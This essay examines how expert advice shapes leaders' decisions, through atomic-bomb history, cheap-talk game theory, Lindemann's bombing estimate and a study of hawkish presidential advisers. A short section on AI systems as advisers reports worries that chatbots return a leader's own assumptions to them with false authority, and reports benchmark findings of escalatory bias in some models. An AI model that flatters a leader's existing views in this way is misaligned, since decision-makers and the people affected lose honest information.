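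Bush's organisation contributed little in 1940 but a good deal in 1941, when the head of uranium research could see the president. The British report probably contributed most. Bush was sceptical before he had it and went to Roosevelt soon afterwards. But American reviews were moving in the same direction, so the report may only have brought the decision forward by some months. Even that would be a large effect, because the project finished only weeks before the war ended. Pearl Harbor then made all military spending easier to approve, and nobody can say how quickly Roosevelt would have moved in peacetime.

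### Similar advice in Berlin and Moscow

Germany had an early start, and its minister of armaments, Albert Speer, was willing to listen. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, briefed him in Berlin on 4 June 1942. By Speer's later account, Heisenberg told him that a bomb was possible in principle but would take years, and Speer was surprised by how little money the physicists requested. Germany could have provided more. Ord notes that its V-2 rockets cost more than the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

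Two months earlier the German team had shown in an experimental reactor that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach. Heisenberg realised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme. The physicists did not ask, so Speer had no such advice to act on. Their reasons are still disputed. Preston (2017) describes a range of opinion, from Thomas Powers, who has some sympathy with the scientists' attempts to clear themselves, to writers who blame their incompetence. Hidden British microphones recorded the scientists' disbelief at the news of Hiroshima, which counts against the idea that they knew how to build a bomb and chose not to.

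In the Soviet Union the physicist Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the air force, wrote to Stalin in the spring of 1942. He had noticed that American and British journals no longer published research on fission, and concluded that both countries were secretly working on a bomb. The Soviet programme revived over the following year, though it still had only about 20 scientists in 1943. It is uncertain whether Flerov's letter had much to do with the revival. A Soviet spy in London had already supplied a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and by early 1942 other agents had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. The MAUD report probably had more influence than a physicist's warning in both Moscow and Washington.

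### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Roosevelt separated technical advice from policy advice at the beginning. In October 1941, Bush told him that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided not to allow this in the United States and made a small group responsible for policy. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) lists its members as Wallace, Henry Stimson, who was secretary of war, General George Marshall, Conant and Bush himself. Bush then told the project's scientists not to discuss policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton, who had both pressed for the project.

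Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, got past this barrier. Hoping to prevent an arms race, he wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In May 1944 he proposed this to Winston Churchill, who wanted no concessions to the Soviets and rejected the idea at once. In August he met Roosevelt, who was friendly and left him hopeful.

Accounts of that second meeting conflict. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that Bohr had little effect on Roosevelt except to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Roosevelt's next actions fit their account better. In September he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home, and signed a secret agreement that rejected telling the world about the bomb as a step towards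 international control. They agreed to continue developing atomic weapons together after the war and to have Bohr watched. Perhaps Roosevelt agreed with Bohr in August and gave way to Churchill in September, but he can't have held the view very firmly if he dropped it within weeks.

Bohr had the standing, access and time that advisers usually say they lack. He was one of the most famous scientists alive, and he met both Roosevelt and Churchill about a year before the bomb was ready, but they rejected his advice.

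Bush and Conant, who had seats in the policy group and knew Washington well, sent Stimson their own memorandum on international control that September. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Stimson's thinking on the subject over the following months as cursory. By the spring of 1945 he and his colleagues also had to finish a war with Japan, rebuild Europe and set up the United Nations. So the scientists' advice didn't fail only because it came from outsiders who didn't understand government.

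### Byrnes, the Interim Committee and the petition

Szilard worked on reactor design in Chicago and had no such seat. In March 1945 Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, with a complaint about "the lack of adequate contact" between the scientists and the Cabinet members who made policy, according to a lecture by the historian Lisa Jardine extracted in *Counterfactual Bomb*. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could see him. Szilard knew many people who knew Roosevelt but hardly anyone who knew the new president, Harry Truman. He got an appointment at the White House through some of Truman's old associates in Kansas City, and Truman's staff sent him on to James Byrnes.

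In late May, Szilard travelled to South Carolina and told Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, that using the bomb on Japan would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. He also proposed that scientists should advise the Cabinet directly. By Szilard's account, Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking made "an unfavorable impression". Both men described the meeting afterwards and had reasons to make the other look bad, but their accounts agree that Byrnes did not want Szilard's advice, which went no further.

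The official route was the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May to advise Truman on the bomb. Byrnes, Bush and Conant were members. Its scientific panel was Fermi, Lawrence, Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The panel reported only later that month on whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. It considered several schemes and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

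The committee had made its recommendation before the panel reported, and the panel then agreed with it, so Zaidi and Dafoe seem to overstate the panel's role when they call it instrumental in determining how the United States used the bomb. Still, if the four scientists had unanimously proposed a workable demonstration, the committee might have reopened the question, so their answer may have removed the last serious obstacle.

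Scientists in Chicago had meanwhile written the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck. It argued against a surprise attack on Japan and in favour of a demonstration before international observers, because the United States would need other countries' trust if it later proposed to control the weapon. Franck took the report to Washington in June to give to Stimson, but didn't get to see him. Stimson's office left the question to the scientific panel. The report later became the founding text of the "control" school in American nuclear policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, but there is no good evidence that it affected the bombing.

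On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The more usual account is that it went up the Army's chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who kept it until the beginning of August. Truman was in Germany for most of that time, and Groves had no wish to help Szilard, whom he had put under surveillance. Ord thinks the petition's main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

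The scientists were also divided, so an official who wanted to use the bomb could find an eminent physicist who agreed. Oppenheimer had disagreed with Szilard in person in May. In July the physicist Edward Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might frighten people into keeping the peace, while most of his colleagues expected it to set a terrible precedent.

### Why the results differed

The clearest difference between the periods is that in 1941 the advisers told Roosevelt how he might get something he wanted, while in 1944 and 1945 they asked leaders to give up secrecy, a monopoly or a quick end to the war. Most of the theories in the previous section would have predicted this difference.

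The later advice was also harder to verify. When Bush asked a committee to check the British calculations, it confirmed them within weeks. But nobody could check whether Stalin would respond well to an early approach, or whether Japan would surrender after a demonstration. Ord thinks excluding the scientists from policy was a large mistake, but he concedes that the value of Bohr's plan is unclear even with hindsight. He argues that the plan would have had little downside, because Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets, but Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much the spies had.

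Lerangis emphasises the differences between Bush, who made deals, understood the state and had colleagues who were used to hierarchy, and Szilard, who was uncompromising and poorly organised. These differences help explain why Bush got a whole research organisation in ten minutes while Szilard took several months to get $6,000. They explain the second period less well, because Bush had no more success than Szilard in getting international control adopted during the war. Part of Bush's skill was asking for things he could get. He generally left policy to the generals and politicians, which made him more welcome but limited what he could change.

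Ord puts more weight on individuals in general, arguing that people such as Oliphant, Briggs and Groves may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more. He admits that his list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and who turned out to matter. Most of the large effects he describes were on the project's speed. His examples of scientists trying to direct what governments did with the bomb are mostly failures.

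### Must an adviser become the decision-maker?

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, concludes from this history that only the decision-maker can reliably affect decisions. It argues that decision-makers may ignore even an adviser who has prestige, access, relevant expertise and good arguments. Understanding how leaders decide improves an adviser's chances, but the adviser still depends on a judgement that can be capricious. In *Linkpost*, a review of the report, Langosco (2022) accepted the weaker claim that advisers need a good model of the institutions they work with, but was not fully convinced by the stronger one.

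The word "reliably" makes the stronger claim hard to refute. Nobody who only advises can guarantee a result, so a single success such as Oliphant's doesn't count against it. But the decision-makers didn't reliably get the results they wanted either. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to cooperate on atomic energy after the war, and Truman later ignored that commitment. In 1946 Truman gave the financier Bernard Baruch the power to set American policy on international control, and Baruch still failed to get an agreement. Authority over a decision helps a great deal, but much of what the scientists wanted depended on other governments.

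Scientists also had one clear success in 1946 without holding office. The Army wanted to keep control of atomic energy after the war. Szilard and many younger scientists campaigned against this in the press and in Congress, and the Atomic Energy Act of that year put the programme under civilian control. Groves was so annoyed that he suspected Szilard of having written it. The scientists had help from liberal politicians, who also favoured civilian control. In 1945, wartime secrecy had left a handful of officials in charge of policy, and scientists had almost nobody else to appeal to. Once the public knew about the bomb, scientists who were refused by one official could find allies elsewhere.

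One objection to Burja and Lerangis is that a single case can't establish a general rule. Zaidi and Dafoe make this point about their own study. One large shock might have changed the outcome, so they advise learning from the many smaller episodes rather than the final result. That helps, but the episodes aren't independent, because they involve the same war, the same few leaders and the same extreme secrecy. The warning matters because people rely so heavily on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience. This case is also famous for a failure, and scientists had more success with arms control a generation later.

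Another fair objection is that the scientists were experts on building the bomb, not on using it. Byrnes plainly thought so, and the scientific panel itself told the Interim Committee that scientists could claim no special competence in political and military problems. A physicist's opinion on whether Japan would surrender was worth no more than a diplomat's, and possibly less. But some policy questions depended on technical knowledge, including how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Scientists warned in 1944 and 1945 that it would have one within a few years, while Groves expected it to take much longer. The first Soviet test came in 1949. Officials who treated the scientists' forecast as a political opinion rejected advice on a subject the scientists knew better than they did.

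Szilard lost his best route to a president when Roosevelt died, but this probably didn't change the result. Roosevelt had already heard the case for international control from a more famous and more diplomatic scientist, and had responded by signing the Hyde Park agreement.

The most serious reply is that international control may have been out of reach in 1945 and 1946, whoever gave the advice. The scientists greatly influenced the American proposal. Oppenheimer taught the other members of a government advisory group how atomic energy worked, then drafted most of what became the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities. Even the technical side of the proposal was flawed, since Oppenheimer mistakenly hoped that mixing in another form of uranium would make reactor fuel useless for bombs.

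Baruch then altered the plan, to the scientists' dismay. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, with the United States giving up nothing in return, and removed the veto on punishing violators. The Soviet Union did not accept it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better plan would have succeeded. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as long as the Soviets might start a war. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb. Andrei Gromyko, his negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

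If Gromyko was right, Truman could have taken all his scientists' advice on international control and still failed, so the failure is little evidence of whether Washington listened to them. The bombing of Japan is a better test of Burja and Lerangis's claim, since the United States could decide that alone. The scientists who objected to the bombing did fail to stop it, but their most senior colleagues had endorsed the plan.

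## Advice the decision-maker cannot check

Roosevelt and Churchill could not check Bohr's advice about the Soviet Union. A leader who can't check advice has to judge it partly by what the adviser wants. She can believe an adviser who wants exactly what she wants, and she should ignore one whose gains are always her losses. Most advisers fall in between. An air force scientist wants to win the war, but he may also want more bombers than the prime minister does. Economists have worked out how much such an adviser can credibly tell her, which is less than he knows but often still worth hearing.

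### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser learns a fact, *s*, that the leader can't observe. He sends her a message that takes no money or effort to send and that she can't verify, which economists call cheap talk. She then chooses an action, *a*, that affects them both.

Suppose a weapon deserves a share *s* of a research budget, and every value of *s* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The leader chooses the share *a* that the weapon gets, and she wants *a* to equal *s*. The adviser wants it to equal *s* + *b*, where *b* is his bias, and the leader knows *b*. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones, so the leader's loss is (*a* − *s*)² and the adviser's is (*a* − *s* − *b*)².

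Suppose *b* is 0.1, meaning the adviser wants the leader to act on a figure 0.1 above the true one. If she believed any number he reported, he would add 0.1 to the truth. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on. She therefore can't take an exact figure at face value, even when it is true.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only whether *s* is below or above some cut-off, *c*. After "below", the leader's best choice is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The adviser will tell the truth on both sides of the cut-off only if he is indifferent between the two actions when *s* is exactly *c*. At that point he wants *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

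*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 1/4 + *c*/2

Solving for *c* gives

*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The leader chooses 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3". An adviser who sees *s* = 0.3 wants the leader to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. He prefers 0.15 if *s* is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

Without advice, the leader would choose 0.5, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. When the adviser sends one of the two messages, her expected loss falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is a reduction of more than 60 per cent, even though she knows the adviser is biased.

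The cut-off falls to zero when *b* reaches 0.25. At that point, even an adviser who knows that the weapon should get no funding wants a quarter of the budget for it. He is no better off if she learns the truth and chooses 0 than if she learns nothing and chooses 0.5. With any larger bias he would always prefer to keep her ignorant, so nothing he says is credible.

An adviser with a smaller bias can use more than two messages. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. Three ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is less than 1/12, so an adviser with a bias of 0.1 is limited to two. The table gives the most informative set of messages for several levels of bias.

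| Bias (*b*) | Credible messages | Cut-offs | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |

The ranges are narrowest at the bottom because the adviser is biased upwards. The leader learns a project's value fairly precisely when an adviser who always wants more money reports that it needs little, but she learns much less when he reports that it needs a lot.

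Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model, meaning an outcome in which neither side would gain by behaving differently, divides the facts into ranges like these. The theorem was right, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

### What follows from the model

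The leader's distrust also hurts the adviser. With a bias of 0.1, his expected loss is about 0.041. If he could commit to reporting *s* exactly, she would choose *s* every time and his loss would be only 0.01. He would benefit from a reputation for honesty, but he cannot prove in a single conversation that he deserves one.

There is always another equilibrium, in which the leader ignores the adviser, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Two people with fairly similar aims can get stuck in it, so a minister ignoring her scientists doesn't show that their interests were far apart.

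The model is also relevant to Burja and Lerangis's claim that an adviser must become the decision-maker to have reliable influence. Suppose the leader lets the adviser with a bias of 0.1 make the decision. He chooses *s* + 0.1, so her loss is 0.01, which is less than a third of her loss from taking his advice. In this example, she loses less by delegating whenever *b* is below about 0.29. This is a decent argument for giving experts authority over technical matters, where their aims differ little from the leader's. It is much weaker for a decision such as whether to bomb a city, because a leader may badly misjudge an expert's bias and remains answerable for the result.

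An adviser with an extreme bias can still be useful if the leader asks him to compare options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so the buyer learns nothing from being told that a good is worth buying but can believe the seller about which is better. If the value of each good and the value of buying nothing are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. A minister who can't trust a laboratory director on whether to fund the laboratory may still be able to trust him on which of two projects to fund, as long as the director has no favourite.

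### Advice against type

Three years after Crawford and Sobel, the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model in which bias can make an adviser more useful. All advisers in the model make mistakes, but a biased one makes more of them in one direction. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

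Suppose a prime minister thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that a project is good, and will go ahead unless the chance falls below 50 per cent. A neutral adviser judges both good and bad projects correctly 80 per cent of the time. If he advises against this project, the chance that it is good falls to about 59 per cent. That is still above her threshold, so she will go ahead whatever he advises and has no reason to ask him.

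An enthusiast recommends 95 per cent of good projects but also 60 per cent of bad ones. His approval raises the chance that a project is good only from 0.85 to 0.90. If he advises against the project, the chance falls to about 0.41, and the decision-maker cancels it. He is the less accurate adviser when averaged over good and bad projects, but only his advice can change her decision.

This result depends on what the leader believes at the start. If she thought the odds were even, the neutral adviser would be more useful. Calvert concluded that a rational leader should, under certain reasonable circumstances, seek out sources that share her leaning. To an outsider, this looks the same as choosing people who will agree with her, unless one of them objects and she changes course.

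Calvert's account is compatible with Crawford and Sobel's because they describe different kinds of adviser. Crawford and Sobel's adviser chooses each message by anticipating how the leader will discount it, while the enthusiast in the example simply reports an opinion that leans one way. Leaders meet both kinds and can't always tell them apart.

### Consulting two advisers

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) examines whether a second opinion helps a leader whose advisers are biased. She consults two experts, one after the other, who both know the facts perfectly. She always gains from hearing both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction, because then neither has much reason to expose the other's exaggeration. Even with opposing biases, she doesn't learn everything from a single round of advice. The published version (2001)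 adds that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

The number of advisers who agree with a proposal matters less than their existing preferences. If five generals all want a new missile, their recommendation to build it may be no more informative than a recommendation from one of them.

The timing of advice also matters. Wolitzky shows that if two advisers both know the truth and speak at the same time, a leader may be able to get it from them by threatening to respond to any disagreement with something both would hate. He notes that the assumptions aren't necessarily realistic. Honest experts often disagree, and a leader who punished them for it would soon hear only what they had agreed on beforehand.

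Adding an adviser can leave a leader worse off. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally who knows less, an expert who knows more but is more biased, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may have to drop the ally to keep the expert truthful. When the expert's advice strongly affects her decision, exaggerating is risky for him because she may go further than even he wants. If she also consults the ally, the expert's advice affects her less, so he can exaggerate more safely. When his bias grows further still, she replaces him with the ally.

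### What the models omit

The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model is never wrong, and neither are the two in Krishna and Morgan's, so the leader only has to judge whether they are telling her what they know. Real advisers often sincerely believe things that are false, and correcting for their motives doesn't remove those mistakes. Calvert's model allows for error, but the leader in it knows how often each adviser errs.

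The basic model also covers only one conversation. An adviser who expects to return next month has some reason to be accurate now. But if he also wants to look clever, he may repeat the conventional opinion instead of reporting an odd result that could turn out to be wrong.

A model that assumes the leader knows how biased her adviser is leaves out trust. In practice she has to guess the bias from the adviser's career, friends and past advice, and she may get it badly wrong, as James Byrnes perhaps did with the physicist Leo Szilard.

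The leader is also assumed never to run out of time. *Communication and Influence* starts from the observation that communication takes time, so people choose whom to talk to and how much. A prime minister who has ten minutes for a subject may hear one adviser properly and the others hardly at all, and so lose the benefit of their opposing biases. All these omissions mattered in the best-known dispute over scientific advice in wartime Britain.

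### Lindemann's estimate

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had been Winston Churchill's friend since the early 1920s. During the war he ran a small statistical office for the prime minister and regularly sent him short papers on subjects from food imports to explosives. Churchill later wrote that Lindemann could explain the issues to him in "lucid, homely terms". Other scientists knew as much or more, but none had such easy access to Churchill.

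On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a one-page calculation. Studies of German raids on Hull, Birmingham and elsewhere suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber would carry three tons on each of about 14 missions in its life, or about 40 tons in total, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. The factories were expected to produce 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. If even half their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes. Lindemann had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit.

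His assumptions were flawed, but his multiplication was right. Half the load of 10,000 bombers is 200,000 tons, which at his rates would make 20 to 40 million people homeless, about as many as lived in the towns or more.

Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the committee behind Britain's radar defences, doubted that the factories would produce as many bombers as Lindemann assumed, or that the crews would find and hit their targets as often. He concluded that bombing houses could not be decisive by the middle of 1943, and could be decisive later only on a much larger scale. Patrick Blackett, the physicist in charge of operational research at the Admiralty, made his own estimate. He later wrote that Lindemann's main mistake was to assume that every bomber delivered by the middle of 1943 would have dropped its lifetime's load by then, which was impossible for a bomber that left the factory in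 June.

The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow made the dispute famous in *Science and Government* (1961). According to Snow, Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate of the destruction was five times too high, Blackett thought six times, and a survey after the war found it was ten times too high. Lindemann's forecast of the effect on people was also far off. An American survey estimated that bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war, even though the Allies had dropped several times the tonnage in his calculation. German morale suffered, but most people kept working.

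According to Snow, ministers adopted the bombing of German towns because Lindemann had influence with Churchill, and officials treated Tizard as a defeatist. Historians have corrected this account. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before Lindemann's minute, the Air Ministry had already ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, so his figures can't have caused that order. Tizard also told Lindemann that he had no fundamental disagreement with the bombing policy, only with the claim about what it could achieve by 1943.

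Churchill was also less credulous than Snow's account suggests. In September 1941 he told the head of the air force that it was very disputable whether bombing by itself would be decisive. In mid-March 1942, two weeks before the minute, he wrote that bombing was not decisive but was better than doing nothing. By the counterfactual test, this is good evidence that he would have continued the bombing even without the minute.

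The minute may still have had some effect. In the spring of 1942 the Admiralty wanted long-range aircraft to fight submarines, and members of parliament were asking whether the bombers were worth their cost. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, who wrote the official history of the bombing campaign, thought Lindemann's intervention was important because it supported the policy when it was in danger. Their claim is smaller than Snow's and more plausible. It is hard to say how many aircraft would have gone elsewhere without the minute, because the Air Ministry was also defending the bombers.

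The models explain part of this. Lindemann was a known supporter of bombing, so Churchill had reason to read his precise figures as a much vaguer message, such as "bombing will do a great deal of damage". Lindemann told Tizard that he meant the paper to show roughly that. The air minister and the head of the air force endorsed his calculation, but they also favoured bombing, so their agreement should have counted for little. Blackett leaned the other way because he worked for the Admiralty. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, Churchill should have heard Blackett and Lindemann together and let each answer the other.

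Lindemann believed in bombing, but he had also given Churchill bad news about it. In 1941 he arranged for David Butt, a civil servant, to examine photographs that bombers had taken during raids. Butt found that among the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Churchill urgently sent the findings to the head of the air force. The episode fits Calvert's theory fairly well, although Lindemann also wanted better navigation equipment, and the findings helped him ask for it.

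The minute is harder to explain by bias alone. Seven months after Butt's report, Lindemann assumed that half of all bombs would fall on built-up areas, because he expected new equipment to make the towns easy to find. If he had wanted only to deceive Churchill, he could have chosen assumptions that were harder to attack. He more likely believed his own figures because he liked the conclusion they supported, as Edward Teller probably did when he promoted missile defence forty years later. Lindemann wrote that people in Hull had shown signs of strain, but the scientists who surveyed Hull and Birmingham had found no panic in either city when they finished their report about a week later.

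An official with production schedules and Butt's report could have tested the main assumptions behind Lindemann's estimate in a day or two. In May 1942 the judge John Singleton, whom the government had asked to review the likely results of bombing, reported that he didn't expect it to win the war by itself. But nobody could check the last step of Lindemann's argument, that destroying houses would break morale, and neither he nor his critics could settle it by arithmetic.

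### AI systems as advisers

Some leaders now ask AI systems questions whose answers they can't check themselves. Goddard (2026), in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, quotes a TIME report that President Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, while Musk was visiting the Oval Office. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, the answer was that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many people would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, crowds did celebrate, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

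The story doesn't show that Grok influenced the decision. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and the story doesn't establish what he intended before he asked. One correct forecast is weak evidence of reliability, especially when many human analysts could have made it.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This differs from Crawford and Sobel's problem because it can arise even when the adviser has no aims of its own. If an answer depends only on what the leader already believes, she learns nothing about the world from it, however well it reads. Dahl's chameleon senator was uninformative for the same reason.

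Citations help only partly. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, points out that when a chatbot lists sources, there is no reason to believe its answer came from them. Staff can still check whether the sources support the answer, but somebody has to pay for their time. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worries that people in authority could come to rely on these systems so heavily that they can't decide without them. A government that dependent would have trouble checking the advice it received.

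AI advisers have one advantage over Lindemann. A prime minister has to guess a human adviser's bias, but researchers can ask an AI model the same question thousands of times and change one detail. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested eight language models this way, all of them now old, in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a summary of the results by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some of the models, including Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2, chose more escalatory responses than others, such as Claude and GPT. All eight recommended escalation more often for the United States, Britain or France than for China or Russia, so a leader who consulted a second of these models would not have corrected that difference.

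## How much advice changes decisions: records and experiments

Researchers can compare many meetings at which different people advised the same president, even though they can't rerun a decision with different advisers. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for American foreign policy from 1947 to 1988.

### Hawks and doves in the room

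The records cover 2,685 meetings at which 1,134 people spoke, from Harry Truman's presidency to Ronald Reagan's. Some were formal sessions of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, but most were informal. Research assistants read every record and listed each decision that the president approved and that could visibly affect policy. They found 950 decisions aimed at adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, such as making a threat, raising military spending or using force, and 248 were cooperative, such as offering talks or aid.

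The researchers wanted to know whether hawkish advisers, who tend to see force as effective and appropriate, led presidents to more conflictual decisions. They estimated hawkishness from people's backgrounds, because it would have been circular to call someone a hawk for recommending force and then use that to explain the recommendation. Using a 1976 survey of 2,119 members of the American foreign policy elite, they trained a statistical model to predict answers to 15 questions about force from facts such as birth decade, education, party, and military or diplomatic service. They then applied the model to the biographies of the people in the meetings. The resulting score is the hawkishness expected of someone with that background, and it can be badly wrong about an individual.

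Even so, the scores predicted what people said. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. An adviser more hawkish than 80 per cent of the others was 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than one more hawkish than only 20 per cent. Presidents also seem to have wanted advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, they asked for information or an opinion in about a third of their statements, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some disagreement.

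For the main test, the researchers averaged the advisers' scores in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the most dovish group of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions, with other measured factors held constant. The president's own hawkishness had no systematic effect.

The tripling compares the two extremes of hawkishness, and few real changes of personnel are that large. In the kind of model the study used, each equal step in hawkishness multiplies the expected number of decisions by the same factor. If the whole range multiplies it by three, a quarter of the range multiplies it by 3^(1/4), or about 1.3. The starting number is also low, since the average meeting produced only about 0.26 conflictual decisions. A diplomatic protest and a bombing campaign each count as one decision.

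### Did the presidents choose the hawks?

A president who already wants a fight can appoint hawks, invite them to the meeting or let them do most of the talking, which makes the hawks look more influential than they are.

Jost and colleagues dealt with appointments mainly by comparing meetings under the same president. They found that only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness lay between administrations rather than within them. If hawkish presidents hired hawks, that share should be much larger. To deal with invitations, they accounted for each meeting's agenda, the number of people from each department and the country's recent military disputes. They also ran a separate test, without using the meetings, that compared the average hawkishness of the council's senior members in each month with American involvement in military disputes. The result was similar.

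These checks make it unlikely that selection explains the whole pattern, but they can't rule it out in a particular case. If a president decides to send bombers and then asks two generals how to do it, the record will still show a meeting dominated by hawks that ended in a conflictual decision.

This kind of selection would inflate the threefold figure. Errors in the hawkishness scores probably lower it, because a noisy measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker. So the study is good evidence that the choice of advisers matters, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

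### Only eight presidents

The finding about presidents is much weaker than the one about advisers. The data include over a thousand advisers in constantly changing combinations, but each president has a single hawkishness score, so there are only eight values to compare. Some presidents also contributed far more evidence than others. The figures below combine formal and informal meetings.

| President | Meetings | Decisions towards adversaries | Share conflictual |
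|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 215 | 102 | 86% |
| Eisenhower | 889 | 417 | 79% |
| Kennedy | 250 | 124 | 81% |
| Johnson | 509 | 91 | 71% |
| Nixon | 453 | 75 | 57% |
| Ford | 238 | 56 | 36% |
| Carter | 48 | 22 | 55% |
| Reagan | 83 | 63 | 71% |

Eisenhower accounts for 44 per cent of the decisions. Richard Nixon, whom historians usually consider more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, has a much lower share of conflictual decisions. But Nixon governed during a thaw with Moscow, and Kennedy during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. With only eight presidents, it is hard to separate the effect of the person from that of the period. The researchers acknowledge that one unusual president could have a large effect on this result. The result does not refute Byman and Pollack's argument that leaders matter.

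The records also have gaps, particularly for Carter and Reagan, because many of their papers are still classified. Jost and colleagues argue that the missing papers would probably strengthen their case, since both presidents had little experience of foreign policy and tended to delegate. That is plausible, but it is a guess about meetings whose records outsiders haven't seen.

The theory has stated limits. Advisers must be able to disagree without fear of severe punishment, so the theory may not apply to personal dictatorships. They also need access to the leader, who must be at least somewhat open to persuasion. Access can vary a good deal even within one authoritarian state. *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025) finds that Chinese experts have more influence when their institutions are closer to the party and the state.

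The records show only part of what advisers do. In *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) describe how advisers can also influence decisions by controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. An adviser who keeps an option off the agenda may leave no trace in the minutes.

### What a department knows

Robert Schub, one of the four researchers, had already tested Allison's claim that officials' posts determine their opinions. His *Informing the Leader* covers 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter presidencies when the United States considered using force abroad. He collected 5,404 statements that 176 people made to the president in meetings or memos.

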